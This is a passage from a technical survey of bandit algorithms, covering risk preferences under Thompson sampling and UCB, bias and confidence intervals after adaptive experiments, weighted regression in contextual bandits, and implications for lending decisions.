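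They suggest that even $\log\log\log T$ would be enough. That is true in the limit but useless in practice. As a variance factor, $\log\log\log T$ would make the draws narrower in most real applications, because it is below 1 until about 3.8 million rounds, and it reaches 2 only at round $e^{1618}$.

Yan and Zhong's theorems assume the same noise distribution for every arm. Halder and colleagues' model lets the variances differ, but their proof outline sets them all to 1. The linear approximation suggests that variance inflation also corrects the risk preference, because it divides the tilt by $\gamma$. With $\gamma=10$, the coin flip's average share against a constant rises from 47% to 49.7%.

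### The price in pulls of worse arms

Making neglected arms more competitive also helps those that are truly worse. An arm that trails the best by $\Delta$ gets about

$$\frac{2\gamma\log(T/\gamma)}{\Delta^2}\ \text{ pulls with inflated variance,}\qquad \frac{2\beta\log T}{\Delta^2}\ \text{ with the bonus,}$$

compared with $2\log T/\Delta^2$ under ordinary Thompson sampling. The table applies these formulas to a million rounds, with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set to $(1+\log\log T)^2\approx13.1$, the value that Yan and Zhong use by default. The last column is an approximation derived here for two tied arms with noise of variance 1.

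| Rule | Pulls of an arm worse by 0.1 | Standard deviation of a tied arm's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 2,800 | about 30 points |
| With inflated variance | 29,500 | 9 points |
| With added bonus | 36,300 | 4 points |
| UCB1 | 2,800 | 13 points |

Both repairs lead to more than ten times as many pulls of the worse arm. UCB1 achieves much of the balance without those extra pulls, so a designer needs another reason to prefer randomized choices. Variance inflation shrinks the spread only as $1/\sqrt\gamma$, so halving the spread takes roughly four times as many pulls of worse arms.

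Yan and Zhong tested the rules on six arms with means of 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, normal noise of variance 1, and 5,000 runs per setting. They measured regret relative to ordinary Thompson sampling, how often a 95% confidence interval for the first arm's mean contained the true value, and the variance of $3N_1/T$, which is zero if the first arm always gets exactly a third of the rounds. As $\gamma$ or $\beta$ increased, regret rose, the first arm's share varied less, and coverage moved closer to 95%. Coverage was already close to 95% at $(1+\log\log T)^2$, and larger values increased regret with little further improvement in balance or coverage.

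For these six arms and a million rounds, the formulas give a regret of about 220 for ordinary Thompson sampling, 2,360 with inflated variance and 2,910 with the bonus. In each case, more than 60% of the regret comes from the arm with mean 0.8, because the algorithm needs many pulls to tell that arm from the best ones.

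## Estimating payoffs after a bandit experiment

After a bandit experiment, people usually want to estimate each arm's average payoff. For example, a company that let an algorithm choose between ads may want the click rate of every ad, including those the algorithm rarely showed. An arm's sample mean, the obvious estimate, can be too low on average even when the algorithm divides its choices evenly between tied arms.

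### When sample means run low

Denrell's covariance formula covers one option and two periods. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for any number of arms and rounds, if the algorithm meets two conditions.

- *Exploit*: if the algorithm would choose an arm with a given sample mean, it would also choose that arm with a higher one, as long as the number of pulls and everything else stay the same.
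- *Independence of irrelevant options*: when the algorithm passes over an arm, that arm's past payoffs have no influence on which other arm it picks.

Under these conditions, the expected sample mean of every arm is at most the arm's true expected payoff. It is strictly lower unless the arm's number of pulls is unrelated to its own payoffs. With two arms, the first condition is enough. Both conditions hold for greedy rules, ε-greedy, Thompson sampling with normal payoffs, and lil' UCB, a relative of UCB1 with a slower-growing bonus. Variance-aware rules can violate the first condition, because a history with a higher average may also have a lower variance and so a smaller bonus. The theorem therefore doesn't determine the sign of their bias.

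The smallest example has three rounds. Two arms pay 1 with probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and otherwise 0. A greedy rule tries each arm once and then pulls the one that paid more, or arm 1 if they paid the same. The biases of the two sample means are

$$-\tfrac12\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\tfrac12\,\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

Arm 1 misses a second pull only if it paid 0 and arm 2 paid 1, and its estimate then stays at 0. If both arms are fair coins, each estimate has a bias of −0.0625. The better arm can be underestimated more. With success rates of 0.9 for arm 1 and 0.8 for arm 2, the biases are −0.036 and −0.008.

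In short experiments, the bias can be as large as the difference the experiment is meant to detect. Nie and colleagues simulated two arms with normal payoffs of standard deviation 1 and means of 1 and 0.75. After 8 or 16 rounds, the bias was between −0.25 and −0.32 under greedy, ε-greedy and lil' UCB. In long runs it nearly disappeared under ε-greedy, but the greedy rule still had a bias of −0.2 after 1,000 rounds, because it often permanently stops choosing an arm whose early payoffs were low.

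They tested three remedies. Data splitting draws two payoffs at every pull, gives one to the algorithm and saves the other for the estimate. This removes the bias, but for a fixed total number of draws the estimate uses only half of them, and in the short experiments the mean squared error rose by 1% to 35%. Inverse-probability weighting also removes the bias, but under ε-greedy it raised the mean squared error to between 2.4 and 4 times that of the plain average.

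The third remedy, Nie and colleagues' own, estimates the expected payoffs by maximum likelihood, accounting for how likely the algorithm was to make the choices it made. It removed 82% to 98% of the bias and lowered the mean squared error in every setting. However, the experimenter must add random noise to the arms' scores before each choice. In the two-arm example, the noise is so large that a greedy rule with accurate sample means would pick the worse arm 44% of the time. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the extra exploration, which lowers the payoff earned during the experiment. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this exploration from that of the statistical correction.

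### When the bias is upward

An experimenter who stops as soon as the results look good biases the estimate upward, the reverse of the hot stove effect, because bad starts get extra data. Suppose an arm is a fair coin, and the experimenter stops after one flip if it pays 1 but flips once more if it pays 0. The expected final average is then 0.625 instead of 0.5.

Choosing which arm to report has a similar effect. If two arms have the same true mean payoff and are each pulled the same number of times, fixed in advance, each average is unbiased, but the higher one overestimates that mean by 0.56 standard errors on average. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

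Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) put these effects into one framework in *Are Sample Means in Multi-Armed Bandits Positively or Negatively Biased?* An algorithm that pulls an arm more often after high payoffs biases that arm's sample mean downward. Stopping early because the arm's payoffs are high, or selecting the arm for study for that reason, biases its sample mean upward. These effects can occur in the same experiment, so the sample mean of an ad chosen in advance may be too low on average while the sample mean of whichever ad won is too high.

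### How much bias an optimism bonus leaves

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out the size of the bias for UCB1 and similar rules. They study algorithms that pick the arm with the highest index $I_t(x,n)$, where $x$ is the arm's sample mean and $n$ its number of pulls. The size of the bias depends on what they call the *effective exploration rate*,

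$$\Gamma=-2n^{3/2}\,\frac{\partial I_t/\partial n}{\partial I_t/\partial x}.$$

If the sample mean changes by $1/\sqrt n$, the number of pulls must change by a fraction of about $2/\Gamma$ to keep the index the same. So when $\Gamma$ is high, luck has little influence on how often the algorithm pulls the arm. When the bonus is $f_t/\sqrt n$, the rate at the horizon $T$ is $f_T$, which for UCB1 is $\sqrt{2\log T}$.

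Let $Z_a$ be the error in arm $a$'s sample mean, measured in standard errors based on the actual number of pulls. With a sample size fixed in advance, its expected value would be zero. Wang and colleagues prove that for large $T$

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_a]\approx\begin{cases}-\left(1-\dfrac1m\right)\dfrac{\sigma_a}{f_T} & \text{if } a \text{ is one of } m \text{ tied best arms,}\\[2mm]-\dfrac{\sigma_a}{f_T} & \text{if } a \text{ is a worse arm.}\end{cases}$$

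If there is a single best arm, $m=1$ and the leading term vanishes. The remainder is at most of order $f_T/T$. The theorem applies to UCB1 if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, or if they are normal with standard deviations below 1.

The case of two tied arms with equal standard deviations shows where the formula comes from. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors in the two sample means. UCB1 keeps the two indices nearly equal, so if the arms have $n(1+\delta)$ and $n(1-\delta)$ pulls, with $n=T/2$, then

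$$\delta\approx\frac{\sqrt n\,(e_1-e_2)}{f_T}.$$

An arm with a lucky average gets more pulls. But the *total* of an arm's payoffs has no such bias: each payoff deviates from the expected payoff by zero on average, whatever happened before, so the expected value of $n(1+\delta)e_1$ is zero. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[e_1]=-\mathbb{E}[\delta e_1]\approx-\frac{\sigma^2}{f_T\sqrt n},$$

which is $\sigma/f_T$ standard errors. The bias in $Z$ is only half of that, because unlucky runs also have fewer pulls and therefore larger standard errors, which make their negative values of $Z$ less extreme.

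For two tied arms with normal payoffs of standard deviation 0.99 and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, $f_T$ is 4.29 and the expected $Z$ is −0.115. If an arm's expected payoff equals some benchmark, a test at the 5% level for whether it is below the benchmark will give a false positive in about 6.2% of experiments. At a million rounds the rate is still about 6%. For a test of whether the payoff is *above* the benchmark, the false positive rate is too low by the same amount. In a two-sided test, the excess and the shortfall cancel to leading order.

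The table applies the formula to UCB1 with a million rounds and arms of standard deviation 0.5.

| Arm | Pulls | Expected $Z$ | Bias of the sample mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single best arm | almost all | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
| One of two tied best arms | 500,000 | −0.048 | −0.00007 |
| Worse by 0.1 | 2,500 | −0.095 | −0.0019 |

Wang and colleagues single out tied arms as the most serious case, but at any given horizon their own formula gives the worse arm a larger bias than a tied arm, both in standard errors and in absolute terms. Tied arms do stand out for how much bias they have given their number of pulls. One would expect almost no bias in the $Z$-statistic of an arm with half a million pulls, yet the bias shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log T}$, and the expected $Z$ would still be −0.034 at a trillion rounds.

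So a bonus can balance the choices and still leave the estimates biased. The bias grows with an arm's standard deviation, so the estimates still somewhat favor steady arms. Suppose an arm that always pays 0.5 competes with a coin flip for 10,000 rounds, and the experimenter then declares the arm with the higher sample mean the winner. By the same approximation, the fixed arm would win about 52% of the time under UCB1 and about 81% of the time under ε-greedy with ε = 0.1.

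A larger bonus reduces the bias in $Z$ but increases regret. If at least one arm is worse than the best, the bias falls in proportion to $1/f_T$, while regret grows in proportion to $f_T^2$. Halving the bias therefore requires doubling the bonus, which roughly quadruples the regret.

A simpler fix, also based on the formula, is to add the missing amount back to $Z$ after the experiment. This requires knowing how many arms are tied, which is often impossible to determine from the data. Wang and colleagues conjecture that arms behave as if tied when their gaps are much smaller than $f_T/\sqrt T$, which is about 0.04 for UCB1 at 10,000 rounds.

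### Unbiased estimates that are not normal

If the algorithm randomizes its choices, an analyst can remove the bias entirely with inverse-probability weights. The *augmented* estimate adds a baseline $\hat m_t$, computed from earlier rounds, to reduce the variance. For each round it records the score

$$\hat s_t=\hat m_t+\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}}{\pi_t}\,(r_t-\hat m_t),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the arm's choice probability, and then it averages the scores over all rounds. In simulations of Wei's design, an adaptive method for assigning treatments, *Design Stability in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) found substantially shorter confidence intervals with augmented estimates than with plain inverse-probability weights.

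But a confidence interval needs more than an unbiased estimate. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes the errors are approximately normal. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues show how this assumption fails in a simple trial in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*. The trial has a million rounds and two arms, both with normal payoffs with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first half, the experimenter chooses between the arms at random. In the second half, the arm with the higher average in the first half gets 90% of the pulls.

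In the second half, each round adds a variance of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, to an arm's weighted total if the arm was ahead, and 1/0.1, or 10, if it was behind. Inverse-probability estimates therefore vary much more across the runs where the arm was behind than across those where it was ahead. Pooled over all runs, the estimates have heavier tails than a normal distribution. A longer trial doesn't remove the heavy tails, since the arm is still equally likely to be ahead or behind.

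A baseline doesn't solve this problem either, because the arm's own noise still adds $\sigma^2/\pi_t$ to the variance each round. In a bandit experiment with tied arms, the choice probabilities may never settle, so the variance stays random however long the experiment runs.

### The square root again

Hadad and colleagues solve the problem by giving each round a weight $h_t$ in the average:

$$\hat\mu^{\,h}=\frac{\sum_t h_t\,\hat s_t}{\sum_t h_t}.$$

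With an accurate baseline, the conditional variances in the numerator add up to $\sigma^2\sum_t h_t^2/\pi_t$. For the estimate to be normal, this sum must be nearly the same in every run. The simplest choice is $h_t=\sqrt{\pi_t}$, since then $h_t^2/\pi_t=1$ and every round adds exactly $\sigma^2$. If the baseline is zero, the numerator becomes

$$\sum_t\sqrt{\pi_t}\cdot\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}\,r_t}{\pi_t}=\sum_{t:\,a_t=a}\frac{r_t}{\sqrt{\pi_t}}.$$

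Reweighted ε-greedy uses this same weighted total to make its choices. Dividing by $\sqrt\pi$ keeps the total's variance from depending on whether the arm's payoffs happened to be high or low. Statisticians needed this property for valid confidence intervals, and economists needed it for risk-neutral choices.

Only the denominator differs. Hadad and colleagues divide by $\sum_t\sqrt{\pi_t}$ over all rounds, or by the sum of $1/\sqrt{\pi_t}$ over the rounds in which the arm was chosen, which has the same expected value. They found that this alternative performed almost the same as the weighted augmented estimate. The alternative is exactly the self-normalised score $\tilde\mu_a$ that would remove Reweighted ε-greedy's dependence on the zero point.

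Zhang, Janson and Murphy, in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, reach the same weights from a different direction. They pick in advance a fixed set of choice probabilities $\pi^{\text{sta}}$, the *stabilizing policy*, and multiply each observation's term in the fitting criterion by $\sqrt{\pi^{\text{sta}}/\pi_t}$. The variance added per round, given the history, is then

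$$\pi_t\cdot\frac{\pi^{\text{sta}}}{\pi_t}\,\sigma^2=\pi^{\text{sta}}\sigma^2 .$$

If the stabilizing policy gives all arms the same probability, that probability cancels out and the weights reduce to $1/\sqrt{\pi_t}$. For a simple comparison of arms, this again gives the self-normalised average. The advantage of this approach is that it extends to regression models, so an analyst can estimate, for example, how the effect of an ad depends on the user's age, even when the outcome is yes or no.

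Both methods require enough exploration. The method of Hadad and colleagues requires the choice probability to stay above a constant times $t^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ below 1, the same range in which Reweighted ε-greedy becomes risk-neutral. The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues is stricter. With a fixed stabilizing policy, it requires the choice probability to stay above a fixed positive minimum. Algorithms with logarithmic regret pull inferior arms too rarely to meet either requirement.

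Square-root weights also don't give the most precise estimate. Suppose an arm has a choice probability of 0.5 for 5,000 rounds and 0.01 for 5,000 more, with payoffs of standard deviation 1 and an accurate baseline. The variance formula gives a standard error of 0.071 for the unweighted augmented estimate and 0.025 with square-root weights. Setting $h_t=\pi_t$ would reduce it to 0.020, but the sum of the variances would again differ from run to run. Hadad and colleagues therefore also propose *two-point* weights, which keep this sum fixed but allocate more of it to early rounds if the algorithm seems likely to abandon the arm.

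### Coverage and width in simulations

Hadad and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on three arms for up to 100,000 rounds, and each arm had at least a $t^{-0.7}/3$ chance of being chosen in round $t$. The expected payoffs were either all equal, 0.1 apart or 0.5 apart, and the noise was uniform between −1 and 1. They compared estimates of each arm's value and of the difference between the best and worst arms.

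Ordinary intervals around the sample mean contained the true value far too rarely when the arms were equal or close together. The unweighted augmented estimate was unbiased, but it had large errors and very wide intervals, and its errors were far from normally distributed when the arms were equal. The intervals from both weighted versions contained the true value about as often as they should. Two-point weights gave narrower intervals than square-root weights and worked even for the worst arm in the widely spaced setting, which was pulled only about 50 times in the longest runs.

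The sample mean often had the smallest mean squared error, especially when the gaps were large. Its bias for the worst arm was largest in the middle setting, with gaps of 0.1. The bias was smaller with large gaps, where most of that arm's few pulls came from the early rounds, before the algorithm had begun to react to payoffs. An analyst who needs only a point estimate may therefore do better with the sample mean, and reweighting is worthwhile mainly for confidence intervals.

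Zhang and colleagues also used Thompson sampling, but kept every choice probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Their two arms were tied in every situation, and they computed 90% confidence regions for the coefficients of a regression model in 5,000 runs. The unweighted regions had poor coverage that did not improve with more data. The weighted regions had reliable coverage without being much larger than the unweighted ones, and they were considerably smaller than regions based on bounds that hold for any sample size. This is strong evidence for the weights, but the minimum probability of 0.05 makes the problem easier. In an experiment with a worse arm, that minimum would also keep assigning at least 5% of the rounds to the worse arm.

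### Data from UCB1 and the role of stability

None of these weights help with data from UCB1, because UCB1 never randomizes and so every observed payoff gets a weight of 1. Some analysts replace the selection probability with the arm's recent share of the pulls and set a lower limit on that share. Hadad and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee normally distributed estimates.

Stability offers another way to get valid intervals. Khamaru and Zhang trace the idea to Lai and Wei (1982), who studied regressions in which each new input may depend on earlier outcomes. Suppose that the number of pulls $N_a(T)$ gets close to a non-random number $n_a$ that grows with the horizon. Divide each payoff's deviation from the mean by $\sigma_a\sqrt{n_a}$. The conditional variances then add up to

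$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf 1\{a_t=a\}\,\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2\,n_a}=\frac{N_a(T)}{n_a}\;\longrightarrow\;1 .$$

The square-root weights are designed to meet this requirement, but here the algorithm meets it without them. The sum is therefore approximately normal, and the usual confidence interval around the sample mean has the right coverage in the limit.

UCB1 is stable, so payoffs can be estimated from its data without weights. ε-greedy and ordinary Thompson sampling are not stable when arms are tied, but adding optimism makes Thompson sampling stable. Stability holds only in the limit, so the bias calculated by Wang and colleagues remains at a finite horizon. This bias matters mainly for one-sided tests.

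Stability is sufficient but not necessary for valid intervals. Fan and colleagues show that under variance-aware UCB with two arms, the usual intervals for either mean and for their difference are valid in the limit even when the better arm's number of pulls is unpredictable, provided each arm is pulled enough times relative to its variance. In the unstable cases, the better arm's count depends almost entirely on random variation in the other arm's payoffs. The better arm's own payoffs are therefore close to an ordinary sample whose size was chosen at random, independently of their values, and the intervals remain valid. But if the analyst combines the two means using weights that change with the horizon, the normal approximation can fail unless the count is stable.

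Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in their review *Demystifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, describe two options besides reweighting. One is to work out the non-normal distribution that the algorithm produces and build the interval from that. The other is to use *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that remain valid at every point in the experiment, so the experimenter may stop at any time. Confidence sequences work with any rule, including UCB1, but they require some knowledge of the payoffs, such as their range or a bound on their variance. In the simulations by Hadad and colleagues, they were often wider than the weighted intervals.

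## Both corrections tested on classification datasets

In most applications, the best arm differs from case to case. A lender sees an applicant's income before deciding, and an online shop has a record of a visitor's past purchases. In a *contextual bandit*, the algorithm receives a list of features $x_t$, called the *context*, at the start of each round and then picks an arm. It fits a model that predicts each arm's payoff from the context. Regret is how much less the algorithm earns than the best rule for choosing an arm from the context.

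Researchers often test bandit algorithms on labelled datasets. In a dataset for letter recognition, for example, each row describes an image of a letter, and the 26 possible labels become the arms. The algorithm receives the features, picks a letter, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. After wrongly guessing E, it learns only that the letter is not E. The experimenter has all the labels, so they can calculate what every other choice would have earned.

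### A model fitted to uneven data

Contexts introduce an error that plain bandits don't have. Suppose a shop shows each visitor one of two ads, and equal numbers of visitors have bought zero, one and two items before. Ad A earns 0.40, 0.45 and 1.00 on average from the three groups. Ad B earns 0, 0.40 and 0.80, so A is better for every group. For each ad, ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 fits a straight line that predicts the payoff from the number of past purchases.

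A straight line fits ad B exactly but can't fit ad A's jump. If all groups see A equally often, the line for A predicts 0.92 for visitors with two purchases, which keeps A ahead of B. But if early bad luck puts B ahead in that group, those visitors see A only 5% of the time, while the other two groups see it 95% of the time. The line for A is then fitted mostly to data from those two groups and predicts 0.60 for visitors with two purchases, so B stays ahead. Unlike the bias in a sample mean, this error doesn't fade as data accumulate.

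Weighting each observation by 1/π gives the three groups equal influence again. The prediction returns to 0.92, and the algorithm switches to A. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes earlier work that similarly uses weighted least squares to find the best linear approximation from ε-greedy data. If the model could match all three averages, the unweighted fit would also be right with enough data, and the weights would only add variance.

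### Three ways to use the choice probabilities

Bietti and colleagues used 525 datasets with one correct label per row (404 of which had only two possible labels), five with several correct labels, and three with graded payoffs. All the algorithms used linear models. Let $\pi_t$ be the choice probability of the arm chosen in round $t$, and let $m(x,a)$ be a payoff prediction fitted to past data. The algorithms that learn from choice probabilities used them in one of three ways.

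- *Inverse-probability weighting* records $r_t/\pi_t$ for the chosen arm and 0 for the others, as in Exp3.
- *Doubly robust estimation* uses the prediction $m(x_t,a)$ as each arm's baseline, so it records $m(x_t,a_t)+\big(r_t-m(x_t,a_t)\big)/\pi_t$ for the chosen arm.
- *Importance-weighted regression* fits the model $f$ that minimizes $\displaystyle\sum_t\frac{1}{\pi_t}\big(f(x_t,a_t)-r_t\big)^2$.

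Suppose the algorithm picks a label with probability π = 0.05, the label is right, so the payoff is 1, and the model had predicted a payoff of 0.8. Inverse-probability weighting records 1/0.05 = 20 for that label. Doubly robust estimation records 0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8 for the label and keeps the model's predictions for the others. Importance-weighted regression leaves the payoff at 1 but counts the row 20 times.

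For ε-greedy with payoffs of 1 and 0, importance-weighted regression was clearly the best. It did significantly better than inverse-probability weighting on 149 datasets and significantly worse on 16, and it beat doubly robust estimation by 164 to 9. It was also the best with payoffs of 0 and −1. Inverse-probability weighting beat doubly robust estimation by 85 to 22 with payoffs of 1 and 0, but lost by 40 to 136 with payoffs of 0 and −1.

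Regression may lead partly because it is easy to compute, whereas inverse-probability weighting and doubly robust estimation require solving a classification problem that the software can only solve approximately. Every version of ε-greedy in this comparison used choice probabilities, so the results rank the kinds of weighting but don't show whether weighting is better than none.

### Why greedy choice did so well

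RegCB, the optimistic algorithm in the comparison, scores each arm by the highest payoff predicted by any model that fits the past data almost as well as the best one. The table shows the number of datasets, out of 324, on which one algorithm did significantly better or worse than another. Here ε-greedy used importance-weighted regression and ε = 0.02.

| Comparison | Payoffs 1 and 0 | Payoffs 0 and −1 |
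| --- | --- | --- |
| RegCB against ε-greedy | 71 better, 4 worse | 121 better, 3 worse |
| Greedy against ε-greedy | 59 better, 6 worse | 69 better, 21 worse |
| RegCB against greedy | 16 better, 8 worse | 69 better, 5 worse |

In every comparison, most datasets showed no significant difference. Much of ε-greedy's deficit probably comes from its random choices. With two labels and ε = 0.02, it chooses the label its model didn't predict in 1% of rounds. If the model is right 90% of the time, this lowers accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which would count as significant in a dataset of 10,000 rows but not in one of 1,000. With payoffs of 1 and 0, greedy's net lead over ε-greedy was 54 datasets, 53 of which came from datasets with at least 1,000 rows.

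Bietti and colleagues suggest that greedy choice needed little deliberate exploration because the contexts were diverse. Different labels look best for different rows, so a greedy algorithm ends up trying many labels. Noise in the model updates and random tie-breaking may also have helped. The ranking changed when they chose the best settings for each dataset separately. Cover-NU, which randomizes among several deliberately different policies, then came first, and with payoffs of 0 and −1, greedy's net lead over ε-greedy shrank to 5 out of 530 datasets.

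Theory supports the explanation based on diversity. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that greedy choice succeeds in the long run only if knowing an inferior arm's expected reward is enough to identify it as inferior. With linear models, greedy choice succeeds when contexts are sufficiently diverse. In a plain bandit it fails, because knowing that one arm has an expected reward of 0.4 doesn't reveal whether another arm's is higher. The good results for greedy choice therefore don't apply to bandits without contexts.

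*RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in simulations based on about 200,000 decisions from an email marketing campaign. Greedy choice earned about as much as algorithms that explore when the model used all 113 context features, but with only two features it did poorly unless the model was regularized. Payoffs were also much more frequent in the two-feature simulation, so the number of features may not fully explain the difference.

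Greedy choice also produces poor data for later estimates. When Bietti and colleagues used each algorithm's records to estimate how well random guessing would do, ε-greedy's records gave much better estimates than those from greedy or RegCB.

### Weighted against unweighted regression

Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits*, made the comparison missing from the larger study. They took two standard algorithms, LinUCB and LinTS, and ran each with and without weights. LinUCB adds a bonus proportional to the standard error of the model's prediction, and LinTS is Thompson sampling with a linear model. The weighted versions fit each arm's coefficients $\theta_a$ by minimizing

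$$\sum_{s:\,a_s=a} w_s\,(r_s-x_s^\top\theta_a)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta_a\rVert^2,\qquad w_s=\frac{1}{\max\{\gamma,\;p_a(x_s)\}} ,$$

where λ discourages large coefficients and $p_a(x_s)$ is an estimate of how likely the algorithm is to give context $x_s$ to arm $a$. With γ = 0.1, no observation counts more than ten times.

LinUCB never randomizes, so its true choice probabilities are 0 or 1, and Dimakopoulou and colleagues instead estimate $p_a$ with a second model that predicts which contexts go to which arm. For LinTS, they average over posteriors from randomly chosen earlier rounds. Both estimates describe the algorithm's typical behavior, not its behavior in the round that produced the payoff. The weights can therefore correct uneven coverage of the contexts, but the proof that inverse-probability weights remove all bias doesn't strictly apply.

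Their simulation has three arms and two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Apart from a little noise, arm A's reward is $\frac12(x_1+1)^2+\frac12(x_2+1)^2$, arm B's is 1, and arm C's is 2 minus A's. Averaged over all contexts, A has the highest reward, 2, and C has the lowest, 0. But the first 50 cases all have features close to −1, where A's reward is almost 0 and C's is almost 2. The table shows how often each algorithm found, within 10,000 rounds, the best assignment its model allows.

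| Algorithm | Model includes squared terms | Model is linear in the features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LinTS | 84% | 39% |
| LinTS with weights | 92% | 58% |
| LinUCB | 51% | 29% |
| LinUCB with weights | 79% | 30% |

With the correct model, weights helped LinUCB most. With the wrong model, they barely helped it, because LinUCB went a long time without trying arm A, and weights can't replace missing observations. LinTS occasionally tried arm A, and the weights gave those few observations more influence.

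Lower bias may not be the only reason for the improvement. Dimakopoulou and colleagues expect the weights to lower the model's estimated precision too, which makes both algorithms explore for longer. The simulation doesn't separate the two effects. Their regret bounds for the weighted algorithms, which assume a correct model, essentially match the known bounds for the unweighted ones.

The paper tests the algorithms on 300 classification datasets. The weighted versions outperformed the unweighted ones, and weighted LinTS was the best overall. Even with weights, LinUCB did worse than unweighted LinTS. The paper plots these results dataset by dataset and doesn't report an average gain. The weighted algorithms had an extra setting to tune, which gave them twelve combinations of settings instead of three, so some of their lead may come from picking the best of more runs.

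### Doubly robust Thompson sampling

*Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling with Linear Payoffs* (Kim, Kim and Paik, 2021) studies problems in which each arm has its own features and all arms share one set of coefficients. In each round, the doubly robust formula gives a payoff estimate for every arm, including those the algorithm didn't choose, so the regression uses the features of all the arms. With $d$ features, the regret bound is of order $d\sqrt T$ in many cases, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ for LinTS. For 30 features, this makes the bound smaller by a factor of about 5.5.

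To avoid huge weights, the algorithm redraws whenever it picks an arm whose choice probability is below a threshold slightly under $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of arms. With ten arms and a threshold of 1/11, weights stay below 11 unless the redraws run out. Redrawing avoids the bias that capping the weights would introduce, but it also means that the algorithm almost never picks an arm that currently looks poor. This is tolerable when arms share coefficients, because payoffs from the other arms can correct that arm's estimate. In a plain bandit with two arms, the threshold would be at least 1/3, and an arm whose probability fell below that after bad luck would get hardly any further pulls.

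In simulations with 10 or 20 arms, the algorithm had lower regret than both weighted and unweighted LinTS, especially with many features. The true payoffs were linear in the features, so the simulations don't show how well the algorithm performs when the model is wrong.

### Newer benchmarks

*Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (Levy and Mansour, 2026) cites a 2021 comparison by Foster and Krishnamurthy, also on more than 500 datasets, in which an algorithm called FastCB did best and RegCB, the earlier leader, lagged behind. FastCB randomizes instead of adding an optimism bonus, and it picks an arm less often the further the arm's predicted payoff lies below the best. Levy and Mansour found no clear winner in their own tests on 18 small datasets.

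The case for greedy choice now looks weaker on hard datasets. *Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models* (Gupta, Tavker and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear model with one pretrained on many tables of data. It compares greedy choice with a rule that bases each round's predictions on a random resample of past data, which has a similar effect to Thompson sampling. Greedy choice had slightly lower regret on two easy datasets, but resampling reduced regret from 1,793 to 1,453 on handwritten digits and from 4,481 to 4,074 on letter recognition. *PFN-TS* (2026) and *BFTS* (2026) also report low regret for Thompson sampling with flexible models.

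A better model can matter more than the exploration rule. On Isolet, a dataset with 26 labels, Gupta and colleagues report a regret of 3,777 for greedy choice with the pretrained model, compared with 4,452 for LinTS and 4,799 for LinUCB. Resampling lowered the greedy regret only to 3,575. They did not compare any weighted algorithm with its unweighted version, so their experiments don't test the 2018 result on weights.

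### Low regret and risk preference

All these tests measure regret, and they could hardly have detected a preference between steady and variable arms with the same expected payoff. In nearly all the datasets, a label pays either 1 or 0, so two labels that are equally likely to be right in a given context also have the same variance.

Importance-weighted regression, which gave ε-greedy its lowest regret, would make it strongly risk-seeking in a bandit without contexts. In that setting, the regression estimates each arm's value by its self-normalised average. By the oscillating-walk formula, ε-greedy with this average and ε = 0.02 would rank a centred variable arm above a fixed payoff of 0 about 91% of the time.

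RegCB has the opposite problem. It keeps the models whose average squared error is within $C_0\log(Kt)/t$ of the best, and Bietti and colleagues settled on $C_0=0.001$, the smallest of the three values they tried. Without contexts, the rule reduces to the sample mean plus a bonus of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_0\log(Kt)}{N_a}} .$$

This corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.03, compared with 1.41 for UCB1. It is close to 0.02, where Haupt and Narayanan saw risk aversion return. For an arm with coin-flip rewards in a two-armed bandit at round 10,000, the bonus is 0.2 standard errors, too little to offset ordinary bad luck.

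Diverse contexts should weaken both effects, because an arm that looks poor in one context may look good in the next. But an algorithm tuned for low regret on classification data could develop a strong risk preference in either direction when it is used where contexts vary little.

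## Screening job applicants with an exploration bonus

When a bandit algorithm makes decisions about people, its unintended preferences can affect who gets a loan or a job interview. Haupt and Narayanan suggest that a lender with a risk-averse algorithm might turn away minority applicants whose credit records are more variable, even if they are as likely to repay as anyone else. They also suggest that recommender systems might hide less mainstream content because the feedback on it is noisier. A platform might favor its own brand's products if it can measure more accurately how well those products suit customers.

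These are illustrations without data. The lending example is based on a law review passage about the separate credit markets of white suburbs and black inner cities.

### Equal repayment rates mean equal variance

*Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) studies a version of the lending problem in which the lender's payoff is 1 if the borrower repays, −1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if the lender rejects the application. Rejection is therefore an arm with a fixed payoff, and lending is an arm with a variable one. The lender finds out whether someone repays only by making the loan, a difficulty called *selective labels* in Wei's *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020). If a group's loans break even on average, ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 would in the long run lend to only about 22% of the group's applicants.

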